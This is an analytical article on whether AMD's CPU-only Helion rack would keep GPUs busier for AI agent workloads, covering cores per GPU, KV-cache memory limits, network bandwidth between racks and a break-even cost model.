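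Large services can run short of CPU capacity. *SwarmX* (2026) describes software that has assigned work to CPUs and GPUs in production for two years. Teams valued it partly because it kept them from adding GPUs when CPU work was the bottleneck. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system manages nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs. But it serves hundreds of AI applications, so these numbers don't show how many cores agents need per GPU.

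Adiletta's experiments suggest that for typical agent tasks, an operator loses little by choosing a chip with more but slower cores, as AMD recommends for sandboxes. The team replayed 39 command-line tasks on a desktop Intel processor. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one sped up the CPU side of the median task by less than 5 percent. Raising the cores' speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz sped it up by only 15 percent, or 34 percent with eight agents running at once. But when Chang's team gave the coding agent Codex tasks heavy in compiling and computation, sandboxes with more cores finished sooner, in tests of up to 96 cores per sandbox.

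The strongest candidates for a dense CPU rack are large fleets of coding agents that spend much of their time compiling and testing programs. Scientific agents that run simulations on CPUs, like Raj's chemistry agent, would also suit one. Document search can use even more CPU time per request, but an operator should first check how much memory it needs. In Choi's tests, the search index alone took nearly 100 GB, although many requests could share one copy. Agents that operate desktops and browsers are harder to judge because they spend much of their time in the sandbox, but part of that may be waiting for pages and windows to load.

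Agents that mostly search the web or run short scripts would gain little from a dense rack, since they use few cores and those cores can be almost anywhere. Most smaller companies would also gain little, even those with coding agents. At Choi's average, 500 coding agents working at once would use about 110 cores, which is less than half of one processor, and a full Helion rack has 128 processors.

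## Would separate CPU racks keep GPUs busier?

A separate CPU rack can keep GPUs busier if agents' tools need more cores than the GPU servers have. But several research teams have traced lost GPU capacity to a shortage of GPU memory, which extra CPU cores do little to relieve.

### How a fixed number of cores limits a GPU

A GPU server comes with a fixed number of CPU cores per GPU, K. An agent step is one model reply and the tool calls that follow it. Suppose the GPU could handle R steps a second if it never had to wait, and the tools in each step need c core-seconds of CPU work (a core-second is one core working for one second). The cores can then finish at most K/c steps a second. An agent doesn't send its next request until its tools finish, so in the long run the GPU can't complete steps faster than the CPUs do. Its utilization is therefore at most K/(R × c), or 100 percent if that ratio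 exceeds 1.

Helios with 96-core CPUs has 24 cores per GPU, so K is 24. If a GPU generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, and agents' replies average 500 tokens, it could handle 20 steps a second, so R would be 20.

| CPU work per step (c) | Cores needed to keep up with the GPU | Highest possible GPU utilization | Idle cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 core-seconds | 10 | 100% | 14 |
| 1.2 core-seconds | 24 | 100% | 0 |
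| 2 core-seconds | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| 6 core-seconds | 120 | 20% | 0 |

At 2 core-seconds per step, the cores finish only 12 steps a second, so at least 40 percent of the GPU's capacity goes unused. At 0.5 core-seconds, the GPU can run at full speed and 14 cores are idle. Idle GPU capacity costs far more than a few idle cores.

Real tools fall on both sides of the break-even point of 1.2 core-seconds. A file search that takes a few milliseconds is far below it. A test run that keeps two cores busy for 30 seconds uses 60 core-seconds, and if every step included one, GPU utilization could not exceed 2 percent. Adding a full Helion rack to the Helios rack would raise K to 479 and the break-even point to about 24 core-seconds. Even then, running such a test at every step would limit GPU utilization to 40 percent.

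The formula gives a ceiling, and actual utilization may be well below it. K should count only the cores that are free to run tools. If managing the GPU takes 6 of the 24 cores, the ceiling at 2 core-seconds per step falls from 60 to 45 percent. A faster GPU raises R. If R tripled to 60, even agents that use only 0.5 core-seconds per step would need 30 cores to keep the GPU fully busy.

Raj's experiments reached this kind of limit. As Adiletta and colleagues summarize them, running more tool processes at once eventually stopped raising total throughput, and the GPU then received less work than it could handle.

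### What a shared pool of cores changes

Suppose a company has two of these GPUs, each with 24 cores. One serves coding agents that need 2 core-seconds per step, and the other serves research agents that need 0.5. If each GPU's agents can use only its own cores, the coding GPU completes 12 steps a second and the research GPU completes 20, leaving 14 of its cores idle. If the agents share all 48 cores, the research agents use 10 and leave 38 for the coding agents, enough for 19 steps a second. The coding GPU's maximum utilization rises from 60 to 95 percent without any new hardware, and two more cores would bring it to 100.

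Sharing also makes planning easier. A company that can't predict which agents will use which GPU would need 40 cores beside each GPU to be safe, or 80 in total, while a shared pool needs 50.

This gain depends on the workloads being different. If both GPUs served coding agents, sharing 48 cores would leave both at 60 percent, and the company would have to buy more cores. If both served research agents, the GPUs would already run at full speed, and a pool would only let the company buy fewer CPUs next time. A CPU rack can provide both sharing and extra cores, so a buyer should work out which it needs.

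Demand also varies from second to second, even among identical agents. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sandboxes that each need a CPU every other second. If each has its own CPU, both CPUs are idle half the time, but one CPU is enough if the sandboxes take turns. In tests on programming and science tasks, the paper's system for sharing a machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserved cores and memory for each sandbox. The tests measured work done on the sandbox machines, so they don't show that any GPU was busier.

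*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much idle CPU and memory capacity could be shared. The team includes two AMD employees. In controlled tests, sandboxes left the CPU idle more than 80 percent of the time and memory idle more than half the time. During tool calls, the idle share of both fell below 20 percent. Records from more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform showed the same short bursts of use.

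A large pool needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one. If 48 sandboxes each need one core half the time, at random, they use 24 cores on average. To have enough cores 99.9 percent of the time, an operator would need about 34, a reserve of about 40 percent. With 20,000 such sandboxes, the average is 10,000 cores, and a reserve of about 2 percent is enough for the same reliability. This favors a rack over a single server, although a few hundred ordinary CPU servers managed as one pool would work just as well. The arithmetic also assumes that agents need cores independently of one another, which would not hold if a company started thousands of test runs at once.

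Sharing can slow tools down when bursts overlap. In an experiment by Chang's team, cited by Adiletta and colleagues, eight sandboxes took 1.22 times as long when they shared 128 cores as with 16 dedicated cores each. Slower tools are a particular problem for agents that try to make programs run faster. Li and colleagues note that if such an agent requests ten cores and gets six, it may attribute the delay to its own code. Their system therefore holds back a demanding tool call until enough cores are free, which makes the measurement reliable but makes the agent wait longer.

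### What the Azure and Texas researchers found

In August 2026, Jirong Yang and three colleagues from Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin reported in *Architectural Implications of Agentic AI Workflows* that conventional GPU servers leave both CPUs and GPUs underused when they run agents. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) describes the study in some detail.

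The team used operating records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran its own experiments with open-source agent software. In the Azure records, a representative request called models several times as it moved between finding suitable tools, running them and deciding what to do next. One experiment used CORAL, a framework in which agents explore open-ended problems over long periods. One workload led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, so the work passed between GPU and CPU hundreds of times.

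CPU use stayed low for long periods, then jumped when tools ran. GPU use depended on the mix of work, and some GPUs were saturated while others sat idle. On average, both CPUs and GPUs had spare capacity, but either could briefly delay a whole job. The researchers concluded that a fixed allocation of CPUs and GPUs is inefficient for agents. This fits the formula above, since one value of K has to cover steps with very different values of c.

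The counts show how often work moved between the CPU and GPU, but not how long the GPU waited each time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, gave Network World a figure that helps a little: tools took at least as long as inference in more than 27 percent of requests. Inference therefore took longer in most requests. Gogia also warned that "average utilisation is beginning to lie to infrastructure teams", because an average hides the moments when one chip waits for the other.

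As a remedy, the researchers propose Agora, a server design that keeps CPUs and GPUs in the same machine. It divides the host's cores into pools for scheduling, orchestration and tools, and shifts capacity between them as demand changes. It gives idle cores to unrelated jobs while protecting the agents from delays when tool use spikes. Agora also assigns more agents to each GPU than its memory can hold at once, and loads the next agent's data before its turn.

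The team reported that Agora raised host CPU utilization by about 30 percent, freed roughly a third of the GPUs, increased generation throughput by 82 percent and cut the slowest response times by a factor of 2.5. When agents made few demands, the unrelated jobs ran at about 95 percent of the speed they would have reached alone.

These results support AMD's diagnosis better than they support a separate rack. Agora freed GPUs by consolidating workloads onto fewer of them, which doesn't require moving any CPUs. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) likewise describes the prototype as a combination of CPU pooling and oversubscribed GPU memory. Adiletta and colleagues say that lending out idle cores helps only if there is other useful work to run, and that doing so mainly raises utilization without speeding up the agents' own tools. A CPU rack would have an advantage over Agora when a burst of tool calls needs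 more cores than the whole server has. Network World gives no figure for how often that happened.

### Why one agent's tool call need not idle a GPU

A GPU usually serves many agents at once, which weakens AMD's warning that GPUs wait for tools. Inference software groups the agents' requests into a batch, and the GPU can read the model's weights from memory once to generate a token for every request in it. A batch of 100 requests therefore takes far less than 100 times as long as a single request. When one agent pauses to run tests, another agent's request can take its place in the batch.

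If each reply takes 5 seconds, the GPU that can handle 20 steps a second needs 100 agents in the batch at any moment to run at full speed. If their tools take another 5 seconds, the operator needs 200 agents, half generating replies and half running tools. If the tools take 15 seconds, the operator needs 400. A service with enough users can tolerate long tool calls without losing any GPU time, but a company with only 20 agents can't fill the batch, even with a separate CPU rack.

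Slow tools and a shortage of cores therefore have different effects. While one agent waits for a website, others can keep working, but once tools occupy every core, the next agent's tools have to queue. *EfficientAgent* (2026) describes many agents and a GPU as a closed loop, in which slow replies also delay later requests. A queue for cores delays them in the same way. With batching, tool calls alone need not leave GPUs idle, but batching doesn't raise the ceiling of K/(R × c).

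### Waiting agents still take up GPU memory

Batching works only if the KV caches of all these agents fit in the GPU's memory, and each cache grows with its agent's transcript. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) points out that while an agent waits for a tool, its cache takes up GPU memory without being used.

The caches can be very large. Arya, Bari and colleagues studied 17 million model calls by a research agent in Microsoft 365 for *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026). The models are confidential, so the team estimated cache sizes from the published design of Llama-2-70B. That model has 80 layers with 8 KV heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token, at 2 bytes per number, for a total of 327,680 bytes per token. By the thirtieth model call in a session, the median context was about 68,000 tokens, which would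 take about 22 GB. The largest 1 percent of sessions needed more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100.

Llama-2-70B is an old model, and some newer ones need far less cache memory. With Qwen3.6, Park and colleagues calculated that 25 GB would hold about 40 typical agent requests, at roughly 0.6 GB each. The same space would hold more than 176 ordinary requests, which have shorter contexts. But some newer models still have large caches. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) examined a group of agents that included two coding agents in commercial use, and reports that their contexts take up 3 to 134 GB with GLM-4.7.

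Even at 0.6 GB each, the 200 agents in the example would need about 125 GB, half of it for agents that are running tools. The H100 in Park's tests has 94 GB, and the model takes up part of that. Memory therefore also limits GPU utilization. If there is room for N agents' caches and a complete step, including the tool call, takes T seconds, the GPU can finish at most N/T steps a second, so its utilization is at most N/(R × T). With room for 100 agents and steps of 10 seconds, that limit is 50 percent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because smaller batches generate each token faster.

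Hong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contexture*, measured this limit by replaying recorded agent sessions on an Nvidia H200 GPU. As they increased the load, throughput peaked at 0.59 completed sessions a minute, at about the load where the memory for KV caches filled up. They then restricted that memory without changing the GPU.

| Room for KV caches | Highest throughput |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million tokens | 0.59 sessions a minute |
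| 1.0 million tokens | 0.45 sessions a minute |
| 0.76 million tokens | 0.35 sessions a minute |

With about half the memory, the same chip completed about 40 percent fewer sessions. Its computing power hadn't changed, so memory must have been the limit.

Park and colleagues saw similar pressure with 32 active agents on one H100. The KV cache peaked at 97 percent full, and the GPU worked on a median of only 22 requests at once. Some of the other ten agents were probably running tools, but requests were also queueing, and the slowest 5 percent waited at least 7.9 seconds. A lack of CPU cores is unlikely to explain this, because the machine had 96 cores for its single GPU, four times as many per GPU as Helios provides with 96-core CPUs.

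If the software discards a waiting agent's cache instead of keeping it on the GPU, the GPU has to process the transcript again when the agent returns. On an H100, Hong and colleagues found that reprocessing 8,000 tokens a second cut other agents' output speed by 42 to 48 percent. In *SAGA*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimate that agents' tasks take three to eight times as long when the scheduler treats each model call as independent and so discards the cache between steps. A simple activity figure can hide this loss because it counts a GPU as busy even when it is repeating old work.

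The software can instead copy the cache to the server's ordinary memory and bring it back later. According to *TripleKV* (2026), the GPU must then set aside space while the cache loads, which lengthens the queue for other requests. Keeping the cache on the GPU avoids the copying. But according to *Continuum* (2025), a call that runs much longer than expected occupies memory the whole time, and the system can deadlock if retained caches fill the GPU.

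Moving tools to another rack doesn't free this memory, because the KV cache stays with the model. It can help indirectly if the tools had been queueing for CPU cores. Suppose each tool call takes 5 seconds, including 3 seconds in that queue. Enough extra cores would shorten a step from 10 seconds to 7 and raise the memory ceiling from 50 to 71 percent. If the tool instead spends those 5 seconds waiting for a slow website, extra cores don't help, and any network delay between the racks makes the step longer. Moving the sandboxes would also free ordinary memory in the GPU server, which could then hold more of the KV caches that don't fit on the GPU.

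Much of the waiting is for users rather than tools. Arya and colleagues found that if Microsoft kept every research session's cache from its first model call to its last, inference would occupy only 5.6 percent of that time. Waits for the user's next message made up 92.6 percent of the idle time. These waits are fairly easy to handle. In the team's simulation, discarding caches after an idle hour cut peak memory needs from 502 to 141 terabytes, while the share of calls that had to rebuild their context rose only from 4.1 to 4.5 percent. With a one-minute limit, the share rose to 14.1 percent, and about half of the increase came from pauses within the agent's own work. Tool calls are therefore harder to handle, because the agent will probably need its cache again within seconds.

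### Which causes of idle GPUs would remain?

Some CPU work has to stay beside the GPU. The host CPU converts text into tokens, launches each operation on the GPU and helps several GPUs exchange data. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that when the host has too few cores, this work runs late and leaves GPUs severely underused. Agents make the problem worse because their long transcripts take more work to convert into tokens, while the KV cache reduces the processing left for the GPU. With enough cores, the first token of a reply arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times as fast.

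A separate CPU rack would keep GPUs busier only if tools had been taking cores that the GPU host needed. That can easily happen, since *MARS* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) describes a shift toward agents whose CPU and GPU work runs on the same machines. AMD advises that GPU hosts sometimes need fewer cores than buyers expect, and operators can follow that advice more safely if the tools run elsewhere.

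| Why the GPU loses useful time | Would a separate CPU rack help? |
|---|---|
| Tools need more cores than the GPU server has | Yes, if the rack has enough free cores |
| Tools compete with the host CPU's own work | Yes |
| The host has too few cores even without tools | No |
| Waiting agents' KV caches fill the GPU's memory | Only if extra cores shorten the tool calls |
| The GPU rebuilds caches that the software discarded | Only if extra cores shorten the tool calls |
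| Too few agents or users are sending requests | No |

An operator can check which of these applies before buying anything. If tool calls are waiting for CPU cores while the GPU has free memory and a small batch, more cores should raise GPU utilization. If the KV caches have filled the GPU's memory and most tool calls start without delay, as seems to have been the case in Park's tests, a CPU rack would leave the GPU about as busy as before.

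## How much does the separation ask of the network?

Moving agents' tools to a separate rack puts a network link between the tools and the model. Agents that exchange only text with the model put very little load on that link, even if a full Helion rack runs tens of thousands of them. The analysts' warning about network demands, which Thomas reported, applies more to other traffic, such as copies of a sandbox's memory or the data that document search produces.

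### What crosses between the racks

If the control program runs in the Helion rack, next to the sandbox, then at each step it sends the inference rack the transcript, including any new tool output, retrieved documents or screenshots, and the model returns a tool call. The command runs in the Helion rack, and the files it works on stay there. If the control program ran beside the GPUs instead, commands and their output would cross the link, but the transcript would not.

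Many inference services require the whole transcript at every step, even when a KV cache saves the GPU from processing it again. In one production session that Chang and colleagues recorded, the control program sent the model 166,721 tokens at the last step and got back 151. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 670 kilobytes sent and 600 bytes received. If the transcript had grown steadily over the session's 261 steps, the control program would have sent about 87 megabytes in total, most of it text that the model had already received. An inference service that stores the transcript could accept just the new lines.

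Chang's team studied ten applications and found that one session can move tens of megabytes between its parts. GUIAgent, the desktop agent, moved more than 10 MB per session in repeated text alone, and its screenshots gave it the most data per step of any application. DeepResearch moved over 20 MB of embeddings per request, made up of about 5,000 lists of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes per number.

The CPU rack also needs data unrelated to the model. A new sandbox starts from an image, a package of files containing its operating system, compilers and libraries. The agent then needs project code, documents or a database, and perhaps the saved state of an earlier session. Web agents also need pages from the internet. Sandboxes in GPU servers need the same data, so moving them to a Helion rack mostly redirects existing traffic and adds only the exchange with the model.

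### How much delay the link adds

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second. More bandwidth does little to speed up an agent that sends many short messages and waits for each answer.

A round trip between two racks in one data center usually takes well under a millisecond. At a cautious estimate of 1 millisecond per call, the network would add about half a second to the 552 tool calls in the Azure and Texas researchers' CORAL workload. If each of the job's 580 model calls took 5 seconds, they would take 48 minutes in total, and the network would add about 0.02 percent to that. Even with a 50-millisecond round trip to another city, the delay would be 28 seconds, or about 1 percent.

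Moving a tool from the GPU's server to the next rack would have little effect on the GPU. A waiting agent's KV cache would occupy GPU memory for 1 millisecond longer in a step that takes perhaps 10 seconds.

Software can add as much delay as the network. *Nexus* (Cary Chang, 2026) describes a platform that runs agents across cloud servers, routers and phones. In one of its tests, moving the program that relays requests into a Docker container on the same machine added a median of 0.03 to 1.2 milliseconds per request, depending on the size and number of requests.

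Opening a new connection for every prompt is slower still. TCP, the usual protocol for sending data reliably, starts by sending a small amount and roughly doubles it after each round trip. If it starts with 15 KB, it needs about six round trips to deliver a 0.8 MB prompt. A control program can avoid most of this delay by keeping its connection open.

Latency matters much more when one tool call sets off thousands of small exchanges. If a test suite makes 20,000 queries, one after another, to a database in another rack, a 1-millisecond round trip adds 20 seconds. The distance to the GPU makes no difference to this delay. If the company already runs that database for other purposes, it may well stay where it is, but for tests the operator can put a copy beside the sandbox.

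Links and machines also fail. If a connection breaks after a tool has acted but before its result arrives, the control program can't determine whether repeating the action is safe. In a test reported in *Nexus*, retrying tasks after workers stopped partway through caused six duplicate file entries per task. A journal of completed actions prevented all the duplicates, but it added an average of 0.93 seconds when nothing failed, more than the network delay for all 552 tool calls. This is a good reason to keep the control program in the same rack as the sandbox, so that a failed link to the model interrupts only a model call. Repeating that call wastes GPU time but doesn't change any files.

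### How much bandwidth text needs

If a full Helion rack ran one agent on each of its 32,768 cores, and each agent sent a 200,000-token prompt every 10 seconds, the rack would send about 3,277 prompts a second. At 4 bytes per token, each prompt would be 0.8 megabytes, or 6.4 megabits, for a total of 21 gigabits per second. That is 0.02 percent of the 102 terabits (102,000 gigabits) per second that AMD lists for Helion.

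Each processor would send an average of 164 megabits per second, which a 1-gigabit office connection could carry. The agents' prompts would approach the link's capacity only if the agents were using a great many GPUs. If each GPU handles 20 steps a second, as in the earlier example, this one CPU rack would keep 164 GPUs busy, or 2.3 Helios racks, and each Helios rack would receive about 9 gigabits per second.

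At the average CPU use Choi reports, the rack could run at most 149,000 coding agents, and their prompts would total 95 Gb/s. That is still about 0.1 percent of AMD's figure, and these agents would need about ten Helios racks.

Traffic can burst above its average, but bursts of text are short. If all 32,768 agents sent their prompts at the same instant, the rack would have to send 26 gigabytes. This would take 2 milliseconds at the full bandwidth AMD quotes and about half a second over a single 400-gigabit link.

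### Traffic that could fill the link

The next table keeps the 32,768 agents and the 10-second interval but varies what each agent sends. The sizes for new text and screenshots are assumptions. The sizes for embeddings, sandbox memory and the KV cache come from Chang and colleagues.

| What each agent sends every 10 seconds | Size | Total | Share of 102.4 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 8 KB | 0.2 Gb/s | 0.0002% |
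| Whole transcript | 0.8 MB | 21 Gb/s | 0.02% |
| One screenshot | 2 MB | 52 Gb/s | 0.05% |
| Embeddings for one research request | 20 MB | 524 Gb/s | 0.5% |
| Memory of a median sandbox at its peak | 0.8 GB | 21 Tbps | 20% |
| KV cache of a long session | 11 GB | 288 Tbps | about 280% |

The network can therefore handle images. Even if a desktop agent sent its last ten screenshots with every prompt, the total would be about half a terabit per second. The last three rows are extreme cases, since few operators would move that much data every 10 seconds, but some designs would move it fairly often.

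One such design saves a sandbox while the model is working and restores it for the next tool call, so that another sandbox can use the memory in between. Chang's team tested this on a coding agent, with software that saved a sandbox only when a model call had lasted longer than a set time. It cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6 and added no more than 0.5 percent to the running time. If the saved copies stay on disks inside the Helion servers, they don't cross the network. If they go to a separate storage system, each copy crosses the network twice, once when saved and once when restored.

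The amount of data copied depends on when the operator saves the sandbox. The 28 GB peak in Chang's tests included temporary data from compiling that the agent would not need again. Saving between commands avoids copying that data.

Saving sandboxes often is also expensive at current cloud prices. Park and colleagues applied Amazon's prices to recorded tool calls. Shutting down the sandbox after every call cut the charge for running it by 65 percent, but the charges for saving and restoring it raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Those are the prices customers pay, which may be well above what saving and restoring cost an operator.

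Helion's division of work keeps the KV cache with the GPUs, so it would cross between the racks only if an operator stored waiting agents' caches in the CPU rack's memory. One 11 GB cache takes about a fifth of a second to cross an otherwise empty 400-gigabit link. The link could handle such transfers for a few agents but not for thousands, and moving every agent's cache at every step would overwhelm it.

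Starting sandboxes creates a different kind of burst. If all 32,768 start at once and each needs a 2 GB image, separate copies would total 66 terabytes. Transferring them would take 5 seconds at 102.4 Tbps but 11 minutes from a storage system that delivers 800 Gb/s. If the rack has 64 servers and all the sandboxes on a server share one copy, the total falls to 128 GB, which the same storage system can deliver in 1.3 seconds. Start-up took a large share of the running time in Zheng's tests, though not all of that time goes to the network.

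Large collections of documents should also stay near the processors that search them. Raj's document agent compared each question with 115 GB of text. Reading that text from another rack for every question would occupy an 800-gigabit link for more than a second. Loading it once and keeping it in memory would use the link only at the start.

Web pages arrive over the operator's internet connection, which may be much slower than the links between racks. Chang and colleagues found that search results ranged from short snippets to pages of several megabytes, and that dozens of parallel searches competed for internet bandwidth. Agents also fetch many pages repeatedly. Repeatedly requested addresses accounted for 64 percent of fetches in one day of records from an office agent. Storing pages for ten minutes eliminated about 12 percent of the redundant fetches.

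### What 102 Tbps could mean

AMD has not explained its 102.4 Tbps bandwidth figure, which Thomas notes is a planned capability that no customer has demonstrated. At least three calculations produce that number, but all of them are inferences from AMD's other products and current switch chips.

The simplest configuration is 128 processors with 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth each. AMD has a suitable network card, the Vulcano 800, which AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes as designed to connect GPUs in different racks. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* reports that each Helios GPU gets three Vulcano cards at 800 Gb/s each.

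AMD might instead give each processor 400 Gb/s and count both directions. It counts both directions for Helios, whose 72 GPUs can each send 2.4 Tbps, or 21.6 terabytes a second in total. AMD's Helios brochure lists "up to 43 TB/s rack bidirectional bandwidth". AMD also has a 400-gigabit network card with its own processors, the Salina DPU (data processing unit). With these cards, a full Helion could send 51.2 Tbps and receive the same amount.

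The third possibility is that the figure describes one network switch. According to a footnote in AMD's description of its network products, the Tomahawk 6 switch chip comes in a version with 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, which also totals 102.4 Tbps. If ServerNews was right to apply the figure to the all-in-one rack, the switch is the more likely explanation, because that rack probably has fewer than 128 processors.

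Which explanation is right affects how much data a buyer could send out of the rack. If the figure describes a single switch, its ports have to connect both the servers in the rack and the equipment outside it, so an even split would let 51.2 Tbps leave the rack. If it is the sum of the servers' network cards, the links out of the rack could carry much less, because servers often share a smaller number of them. The announcement that Gibson carried promises connections to separate inference systems but doesn't give their speed. The speed hardly matters for text, since the 21 Gb/s of prompts would use about 5 percent of one 400-gigabit link.

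The inference rack, Helios, may have less bandwidth for this traffic than Helion. It has separate networks for traffic among its own GPUs, for traffic to GPUs in other racks, and for users and data. Agents' prompts would normally arrive on the third network, the front end, which Fierce Network says runs on 400 Gbps Salina cards. If each of the 18 trays has one card, the front end can receive 7.2 Tbps, about 7 percent of Helion's figure. Prompts would fit easily within that, but they could queue behind much larger transfers because the Salina cards also handle storage and help manage KV caches.

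AMD argues that the network increasingly determines how well AI systems perform. Much of its argument is about GPUs exchanging intermediate results while training or running one large model. Helion's separation adds none of that traffic, because it doesn't change the GPUs or the links among them.

### When separating parts made an agent slower

The strongest evidence for the analysts' warning comes from a placement experiment by Chang and colleagues. They tested one of their ten applications, RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which answers questions from documents. It combines an embedding service, a vector database that finds the closest matches, and a small language model that writes the answer.

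The team first put each part on its own server, and network communication took 67.5 percent of the running time. They then moved the embedding service and the vector database onto one server. This cut network communication to almost none of the running time and made the application 2.8 times as fast under light load and 4.5 times as fast under heavy load.

The last figure can't explain the whole gain under heavy load. Removing something that takes 67.5 percent of the time makes a job at most 3.1 times as fast. Either the network took a larger share of the time under the heaviest load, or faster transfers also shortened the queues for the other parts.

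The application ran 4.5 times as fast even though the language model was still on a different server. The slow link was between the embedding service and the database, which exchange large amounts of numerical data. Helion would instead put a link between the tools and the language model, where RAG sends only a question and some retrieved text. So the experiment is not evidence that separating tools from the language model is slow.

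It does point to a risk for document agents, because embedding models often run on GPUs. An operator who put the vector database in a CPU-only rack and left the embedding model on a GPU elsewhere would recreate the arrangement that slowed Chang's application. The operator could run a small embedding model on Helion's CPUs, or keep the database beside the GPU that does the embedding. The all-in-one rack would put both in one cabinet, but probably on different servers.

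How serious this would be depends on the speed of the link, which Chang and colleagues don't give. Their link became congested with only ten requests at once. If each request moved 20 MB, as in DeepResearch, ten would take 1.6 seconds over a 1-gigabit link but only 2 milliseconds over an 800-gigabit one. A faster link would not remove all of the overhead, because CPUs also have to pack the data for sending and unpack it on arrival.

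*Nexus* compared running work beside its data with running it on a cloud server that fetches the data first. A new task started every second, and each had to compute checksums of its input within two seconds. With 1-kilobyte inputs, every task met its deadline in both locations, even when the cloud server could use only a quarter of a CPU core. With 16-megabyte inputs, the results depended on where the work ran.

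| CPU cores allowed in the cloud | On time, processed beside the data | On time, processed in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 of 80 | 51 of 80 |
| 1 | 80 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| 2 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

This supports keeping large files near the tools that read them, but it is limited evidence about the network. The inputs needed only about 134 megabits per second. The cloud server had to fetch the data and compute the checksums, while the other arrangement had extra processors beside the data to compute them. Everything also ran on one physical machine, so no data crossed a real link between racks.

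*Nexus* reports that the faster location for complete agents varied with the workload, because waiting for the model and coordinating the steps also take time. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since moving an agent a short distance away has little effect when it spends most of its time waiting for a model and exchanges little data with it.

### Which agents would strain the network?

Coding agents are the best candidates for a dense CPU rack and among the easiest to separate from their models. The project, compiler and tests stay with the sandbox, and the agent sends mostly text to the GPU. A company with 500 such agents, each sending a full 0.8 MB prompt every 10 seconds, would need 320 megabits per second, which its existing network could probably carry. On delay and bandwidth, the analysts' warning is weak for these agents.

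Desktop agents need more bandwidth to send screenshots, but they still use only a small part of what a modern data-center network offers. Scientific agents resemble coding agents in their network use if their simulations read local data. If they read large datasets from shared storage, the link to that storage needs checking before the link to the GPUs.

The warning applies much more strongly to document agents whose database and embedding model would be in different racks, and to services that keep moving sandboxes or KV caches to remote storage. A faster network helps in these cases, but keeping the data next to the program that uses it may help more.

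Even a lightly used link takes work to set up. Sandboxes run code written by a model, so the operator has to control which machines they can reach. The operator also has to encrypt prompts that leave the rack and diagnose failed connections. This work depends little on how much data the agents send, and it may be the most expensive part of the network for a smaller customer.

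## Would the savings survive the cost of deploying it?

The savings should exceed the cost of deployment if a shortage of CPU cores is limiting GPU utilization and the operator buys roughly as many cores as it lacks. That is much less certain if the operator buys a full rack and GPU utilization rises only slightly. The exact balance can't be calculated yet because coverage of Helion through mid-November gave no price for the rack or its network.

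### The break-even condition

Suppose a fleet of GPUs costs G and spends a share u0 of its capacity on useful work. If utilization rises to u1, the operator can do the same work with a fleet only u0/u1 times as large. The saving is

G × (1 − u0/u1)

The operator comes out ahead only if the savings exceed the added cost of CPU racks, network, power, integration and operation, minus the value of any host CPUs that the GPU servers no longer need.

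Mujtaba reported a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per Helios rack, so ten racks would cost about $52.5 million. Assuming utilization starts at 50 percent and rises to 55 percent, the same work would need 9.1 percent less GPU capacity, worth about $4.8 million.

The price of Helios is uncertain too. An earlier TechRadar article valued a Helios rack displayed at an industry summit at roughly $3 million. The table shows the savings on ten racks at both prices.

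| Assumed rise in utilization | GPU capacity saved | Saving at $5.25 million per rack | Saving at $3 million per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 14.3% | $7.5 million | $4.3 million |
| 50% to 52% | 3.8% | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |
| 50% to 55% | 9.1% | $4.8 million | $2.7 million |
| 50% to 60% | 16.7% | $8.8 million | $5.0 million |
| 80% to 85% | 5.9% | $3.1 million | $1.8 million |

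A gain of five percentage points is worth more than twice as much to an operator who starts at 30 percent as to one who starts at 80 percent.

The formula also assumes that the operator can buy any fraction of a rack. Buying nine Helios racks instead of ten requires utilization of at least 55.6 percent. An operator who already owns ten gets no money back at 55 percent, but does gain capacity for 10 percent more work. That capacity has value if customers want the extra work or if it postpones the next purchase.

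### What the saving has to pay for

Here is a possible four-year budget for one full CPU-only Helion beside the ten Helios racks. The costs are invented to show how the parts add up.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| CPU rack, at about $23,400 per processor with its memory and share of the rack | $3.0 million |
| Network, at $3,000 for each of 128 fast ports | $0.4 million |
| Integration | $0.5 million |
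| Operation, at $200,000 a year | $0.8 million |
| Power, minus what the avoided GPU capacity would have used | −$0.4 million |
| Host CPUs no longer needed | $0 |
| Total | $4.3 million |

The operator would gain about $0.5 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the GPU fleet. It would lose $1.6 million if each Helios rack cost $3 million, and about $2.8 million if each rack cost $5.25 million but utilization reached only 52 percent.

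In this budget, the network takes 8 percent of the GPU saving, even with a fast port for every processor, which is far more than agents that exchange only text need. Integration and operation together take 27 percent. In their summary in Thomas's article, the analysts warned about both deployment and cost, and the engineers' time may well cost more than the network.

The budget subtracts nothing for host CPUs because Helios includes them and needs them to run its GPUs. An operator that specifies its own GPU servers could choose smaller host chips and count the difference as a saving. An operator that already rents CPU servers for sandboxes could subtract the rent.

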